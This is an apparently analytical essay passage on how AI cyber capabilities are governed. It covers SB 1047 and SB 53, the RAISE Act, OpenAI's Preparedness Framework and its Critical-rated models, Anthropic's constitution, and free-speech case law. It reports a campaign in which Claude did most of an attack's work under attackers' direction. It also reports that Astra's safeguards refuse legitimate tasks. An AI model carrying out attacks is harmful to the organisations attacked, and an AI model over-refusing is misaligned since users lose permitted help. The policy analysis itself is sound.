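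The usual objection is that finding flaws faster does not mean fixing them faster. Suppose a software company finds 100 flaws a month and fixes all of them. With a model, it finds 200 a month but can fix only 130, because people still have to check that each fix doesn't break something else. After six months, 420 known flaws remain unfixed. The company has still fixed more than it would have without the model, so its customers are better off if attackers can't find the rest. If attackers have a similar model, they may find some of the 420 before the company fixes them.

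Attackers don't need to test as much as defenders do, because a criminal may be satisfied with an exploit that works on one victim in ten. A fix that crashes the systems of one customer in ten is a disaster for the company that issued it. Lohn lists the need for reliability and heavier bureaucracy among the disadvantages of defence. A model that writes better fixes would help with reliability, but people would still have to approve them.

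Mosk's figures don't settle this objection, because disclosing a flaw is only an early step in protecting people from it. The vendor has to write a fix and every customer has to install it. If vendors fix 90% of the flaws they disclose, and 60% of customers install each fix within a month, disclosing a flaw protects an average of only 54% of customers within that month. Doubling the number of disclosures doesn't change that percentage, but it exposes customers who don't install fixes to twice as many published flaws.

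The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, considers it unclear whether the latest cyber models will make organisations more or less resilient overall. For the small company, that may depend on who maintains its software. If it uses an online service whose provider installs fixes centrally, it can benefit from AI-assisted defence without doing anything. A better fix will not help if the company runs its own old server and nobody has time to update it, and an attacker's agent may use the published notice to find the flaw.

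## How laws and company policies draw the line

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to decide how far a developer should be responsible for information that people could have found without its model. Their rules treat three kinds of output differently: a textbook-style explanation of a general type of attack, a plan for breaking into a named organisation put together from public facts, and an attack that an agent carries out.

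### Two exclusions in California

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 but signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing "catastrophic risk", summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't ban any release.

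SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude public information, but they define it differently. SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was otherwise "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". SB 53 excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model".

SB 1047's exclusion did not specify whether an ordinary person had to understand the information or only be able to get it. Anyone can download an advanced research paper, but few people can use one. If access was enough, plain instructions that a model wrote from the paper might still have qualified. They probably wouldn't under SB 53, because their form is very different from the paper's. But SB 53 does not mention an ordinary person, so information may count as public even if only a specialist would know where to look.

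The laws also differ on which public sources count. SB 53 excludes all foundation models, meaning any broadly trained, general-purpose models, including small or old ones. SB 1047 excluded only the models it covered, mainly those that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train, so a smaller downloadable model could have counted. In effect, SB 53 sets the baseline at what people could find without language models, and a developer can't excuse its new model by showing that older models give the same information. It is less clear whether a model's answer counts once somebody posts it on a public forum, since a forum is not a foundation model.

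| Output | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook explanation | Excluded, because people can get it from the book | Excluded, because the book has it in a similar form |
| Plan for a named target, from public facts | Unclear. The facts are accessible but the plan isn't, and "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure could count as a critical harm | Probably not public in a similar form, but outside the law anyway, because the model only gives advice |
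| Attack that an agent carries out | Covered if the damage is great enough, since an attack is more than information | Covered if the damage is great enough and no human meaningfully supervises the agent |

Both laws concern only disasters. SB 53 applies to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The median loss from a breach is nearly $3 million, so at that rate one incident would have to hit more than 330 organisations to reach $1 billion. The novice's attack on the small company falls far below that threshold.

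### Advice about weapons, conduct in cyberattacks

SB 53 has a stricter test for public information than SB 1047 had, but the test makes no difference to the SB 53 entry for the attack plan. The law covers "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but for cyberattacks it covers only conduct by the model itself "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If an assistant gives someone an excellent plan for a cyberattack and the person carries it out, the incident falls outside the definition, even if no library contains anything like the plan.

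The words "substantially similar form" matter mostly for weapons. They exclude a model that repeats a published laboratory method, but probably not one that assembles a workable method from twenty papers.

There are reasons to treat the two dangers differently. Security staff need detailed advice about attacks every day, and anyone who uses it to break in is already committing a crime. RAND's trial also suggests that advice alone rarely got people through a difficult attack in 2025. But SB 53's wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap for agents with human operators. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude did most of the work, while people chose the goals and directed the final download. That may well count as meaningful human supervision, even though those people were the attackers, because SB 53 doesn't specify whether the oversight has to be lawful. If unlawful oversight counts, an attacker who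 checks on an agent regularly could keep the attack outside the law's scope, even if it does the same damage.

SB 1047 left a smaller gap. It covered attacks on critical infrastructure whether or not a person was supervising, and it had a separate category for criminal conduct by a model with "limited" human oversight.

New York has copied California's definition. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same exclusion for public information and the same split between weapons and cyberattacks. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), includes both. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York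 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

An earlier version of the New York bill, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, also included a causation test. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. This test comes closer to measuring uplift than one based on whether the information was public, because a model could be a substantial factor while using only public facts, or could reveal something new that made no difference to the attack. But a court can apply the test only after the harm, and, as with incident reports, it is hard to show what the attacker would have done without the model.

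### What OpenAI counts as new

Companies' own policies cover more than these laws require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks and what it must do when a model acquires them. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it creates a risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same outcome without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021.

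OpenAI's definition of an outcome includes its scale, who causes it and what it costs. Suppose ten specialists could already shut down a power grid for $5 million, using methods from textbooks. If a model let one novice do it for $5,000, the outcome would be net new, because no novice could have done it at that price before. The test therefore covers most of what the argument from public availability leaves out, such as labour, cost and the number of possible attackers.

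But OpenAI uses the net new test to decide which kinds of risk to track. It judges each model against thresholds instead, and only the biological threshold includes a comparison with other resources.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
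| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | None |
| Cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | None |

OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, which include textbooks and search engines but not ChatGPT. To apply it directly, OpenAI would need a control group to show how novices do with those tools. It can test for the cyber thresholds by running an agent against a protected system and seeing whether the agent gets in.

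A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automates attacks, and that the High threshold could miss this. The framework's wording might cover such a case, because it gives automation as only one way of removing bottlenecks. Still, an assistant that doubled novices' success rate without automating anything could easily fall below the threshold. This gap matters less now that agents can complete long attacks, but it would have been serious when most people used models as chatbots.

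OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and European rules, has a related weakness because its lowest cyber tier covers both help "equivalent to publicly available resources" and "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. The textbook explanation and the plan for a named target would probably both belong in this tier. The lowest tier for biological and other weapons is narrower, covering minimal advantage over public information or minor help to experts.

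The Preparedness Framework also has a moving baseline. Its section on marginal risk says OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out. If the least careful developer lowered its standards every year, OpenAI could do the same and still be more careful.

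### The first Critical model

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, was the first to meet the company's Critical cyber threshold.

The evidence was about what Astra could do alone. It got a perfect score on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. No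 book could have described those flaws. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which sells the model and didn't test how much it would help a novice.

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet the new security controls it had announced in August. This complied with the framework only if those controls were already an adequate standard, and OpenAI itself decided whether they were.

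When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. For everyone else, it trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added monitoring. In a set of tests that tried to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that 91.5% rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts would get through is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the refusals, so this is only a rough illustration of why it relies on several layers.

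These safeguards may also block honest users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Textbooks don't have this problem because they can't refuse anyone.

OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in November. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says that the company gave the model to a small group of vetted customers and planned to extend access to all approved members of its programme for advanced security work. Swire's reasoning favours separating defenders from attackers in this way, as long as the vetting works.

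In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company would revise its Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI still used the cyber thresholds from the 2025 version in its September decision on Astra.

### Teaching lockpicking and breaking in

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice. It gives the example of two locksmiths. The one who breaks into a house is more culpable than the one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks in, though both may have done something wrong.

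A textbook explanation is clearly like teaching the lockpicking class. An agent that runs the commands is closer to the locksmith who breaks into the house, even if a user told it to run them. The same passage treats harm that Claude causes on instruction as less serious than harm it causes on its own initiative. An agent following instructions is therefore worse than a teacher, because it causes the harm directly, but better than an agent that does so unprompted.

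A plan for attacking a named target is harder to classify. As with a lockpicking class, someone else will carry out the act. But a teacher in front of 20 students doesn't know which house any of them might enter, while an assistant that writes the plan has been given the target. The assistant is more like a locksmith who privately explains how to open a particular neighbour's door.

Claude's constitution lists several considerations, including how much Claude's help adds to what people can already get, the probability and severity of harm, and whether Claude gives general information or step-by-step instructions. Public availability is therefore one factor among several, whereas under SB 53 it can be decisive. A model following the constitution could refuse to assemble a plan from entirely public facts because the harm would be severe and there were signs of bad intent, even though its help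 would add little new information.

Under the constitution, Claude should also consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask how a common type of attack works and one of them means harm. Refusing would inconvenience 999 people and barely hinder the attacker, who can read a textbook. If 1,000 people ask for a plan to break into a particular hospital, far more of them are likely to mean harm, and the honest ones can usually show that the hospital hired them.

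Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets some absolute limits. One is that Claude should never take part in cyber operations that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage, however much of the relevant information is already public. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow these instructions.

### Instructional books and free speech

American lawmakers have less freedom to restrict textbooks than companies have to restrict their models. The First Amendment protects most speech, including speech that could help a criminal. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can't punish people for advocating crime unless they mean to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A book that someone reads months after publication will rarely meet that test.

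The best-known exception is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993, James Perry followed much of its advice when he murdered three people for money, and the victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him. To get an early ruling on the constitutional issue, Paladin conceded that it had intended to help criminals and had helped Perry. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, because the claim was about helping with a crime rather than advocating an idea. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

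Rice v. Paladin is a poor precedent against security textbooks, because the court suggested that publishers might not be liable merely for knowing or foreseeing that somebody would misuse a book. Security textbook writers know that a few readers may be criminals, but they write for the others. Paladin conceded that it intended to help criminals, and the court thought that a jury could have inferred this from the book and its marketing even without the concession.

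The law professor Eugene Volokh tried to find a more general rule in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He was wary of relying on intent, because two people can publish the same words for different reasons and a jury may guess wrongly about which is which. He argued that the law should protect speech that helps criminals except in three situations:

- The speaker tells it to a few people and knows that they are likely to use it for crime.
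- It has virtually no lawful use.
- It could lead to extraordinarily serious harm, on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack.

A security textbook falls into none of these situations. Its publisher sells it to the public, it has many lawful uses, and it rarely determines whether a catastrophe happens. A plan for attacking a named company, written for a user who has said he wants revenge, looks much more like the first situation. If a human consultant wrote the plan, Volokh's rule would allow punishment even if every fact in it came from public websites.

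It is unclear how this rule applies to a model, because it depends on what the speaker knows, and there may be no one at the company who has seen the conversation. The developer knows that some of its users are criminals, but a publisher knows that about its readers too. A court might treat a warning from the company's monitoring system as knowledge. A company that monitors its users would then have more legal exposure than one that doesn't, unless the law also required monitoring.

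Courts also have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech. Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally is, because developers have rights as creators and users have rights to receive information and to speak through the models. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal trial judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Her ruling doesn't bind other courts.

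The free speech argument is weakest when a language model acts as an agent. Someone who breaks into a network by typing commands can't use the fact that commands are words as a defence. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the software did. A judge could treat an agent's commands the same way. The developer's liability would still be uncertain, because a user chose the target and the developer may have tried to prevent the attack.

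### Who has to prove it

Most of these rules leave somebody to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Developers can release a model in the meantime if critics have to prove that it adds risk, but must wait if they themselves have to prove that it doesn't.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't specify who has to show that a "substantially similar" source exists. A developer assesses its own models and publishes a summary, so it is also the first to decide whether information counts as public. It breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 1047 would have put more of the burden on developers by requiring them to take reasonable care before release and pay for an independent audit every year.

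OpenAI's policy is stricter than the law when a model's abilities are in doubt. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This doubt therefore counts against releasing a model without safeguards. But OpenAI also decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and any doubt about them is resolved in favor of the company, which wants to sell the model.

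There are reasonable arguments for making critics prove that a model is dangerous. Publishers don't have to prove that a textbook is harmless, and few textbooks would exist if they did. Kapoor and colleagues found most of the misuse studies they examined incomplete, so a rule that accepted weak evidence of danger would have restricted models on poor grounds. Delaying a model also harms defenders, who have to go without it. Large companies can also afford long trials more easily than small ones.

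Developers have the evidence because they can test a model without its safeguards and read the records of misuse, while outside critics need permission to do either. Most of the people who would suffer from a mistake don't profit from the release.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. Suppose a trial finds that an assistant raises novices' success rate by 10 points, with a margin of error of 20 points either way. The true effect could be anything from a 10-point loss to a 30-point gain, so a critic who had to prove that the assistant adds risk would fail, and so would a developer who had to prove that it adds less than 5 points. Even if 20% of novices succeed with or without the assistant, a trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point uplift, and RAND's trial had only 157 people in total.

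A few successful tests can prove that an agent is able to attack a protected network, but a failed test proves much less, because a better controlling program or a larger budget might have changed the result. OpenAI therefore treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testing cannot prove that an agent is harmless, so a rule that required such proof would amount to a ban.

A more workable rule would require the developer to run specified tests and publish the results, and would require anyone who wanted to restrict the model to show that those results justified the restriction. The developer of a chatbot that explains what a textbook explains could reasonably have little to do. A developer should have to do much more before releasing an open-weight agent that can break into networks, because nobody can recall the copies if the tests missed something.
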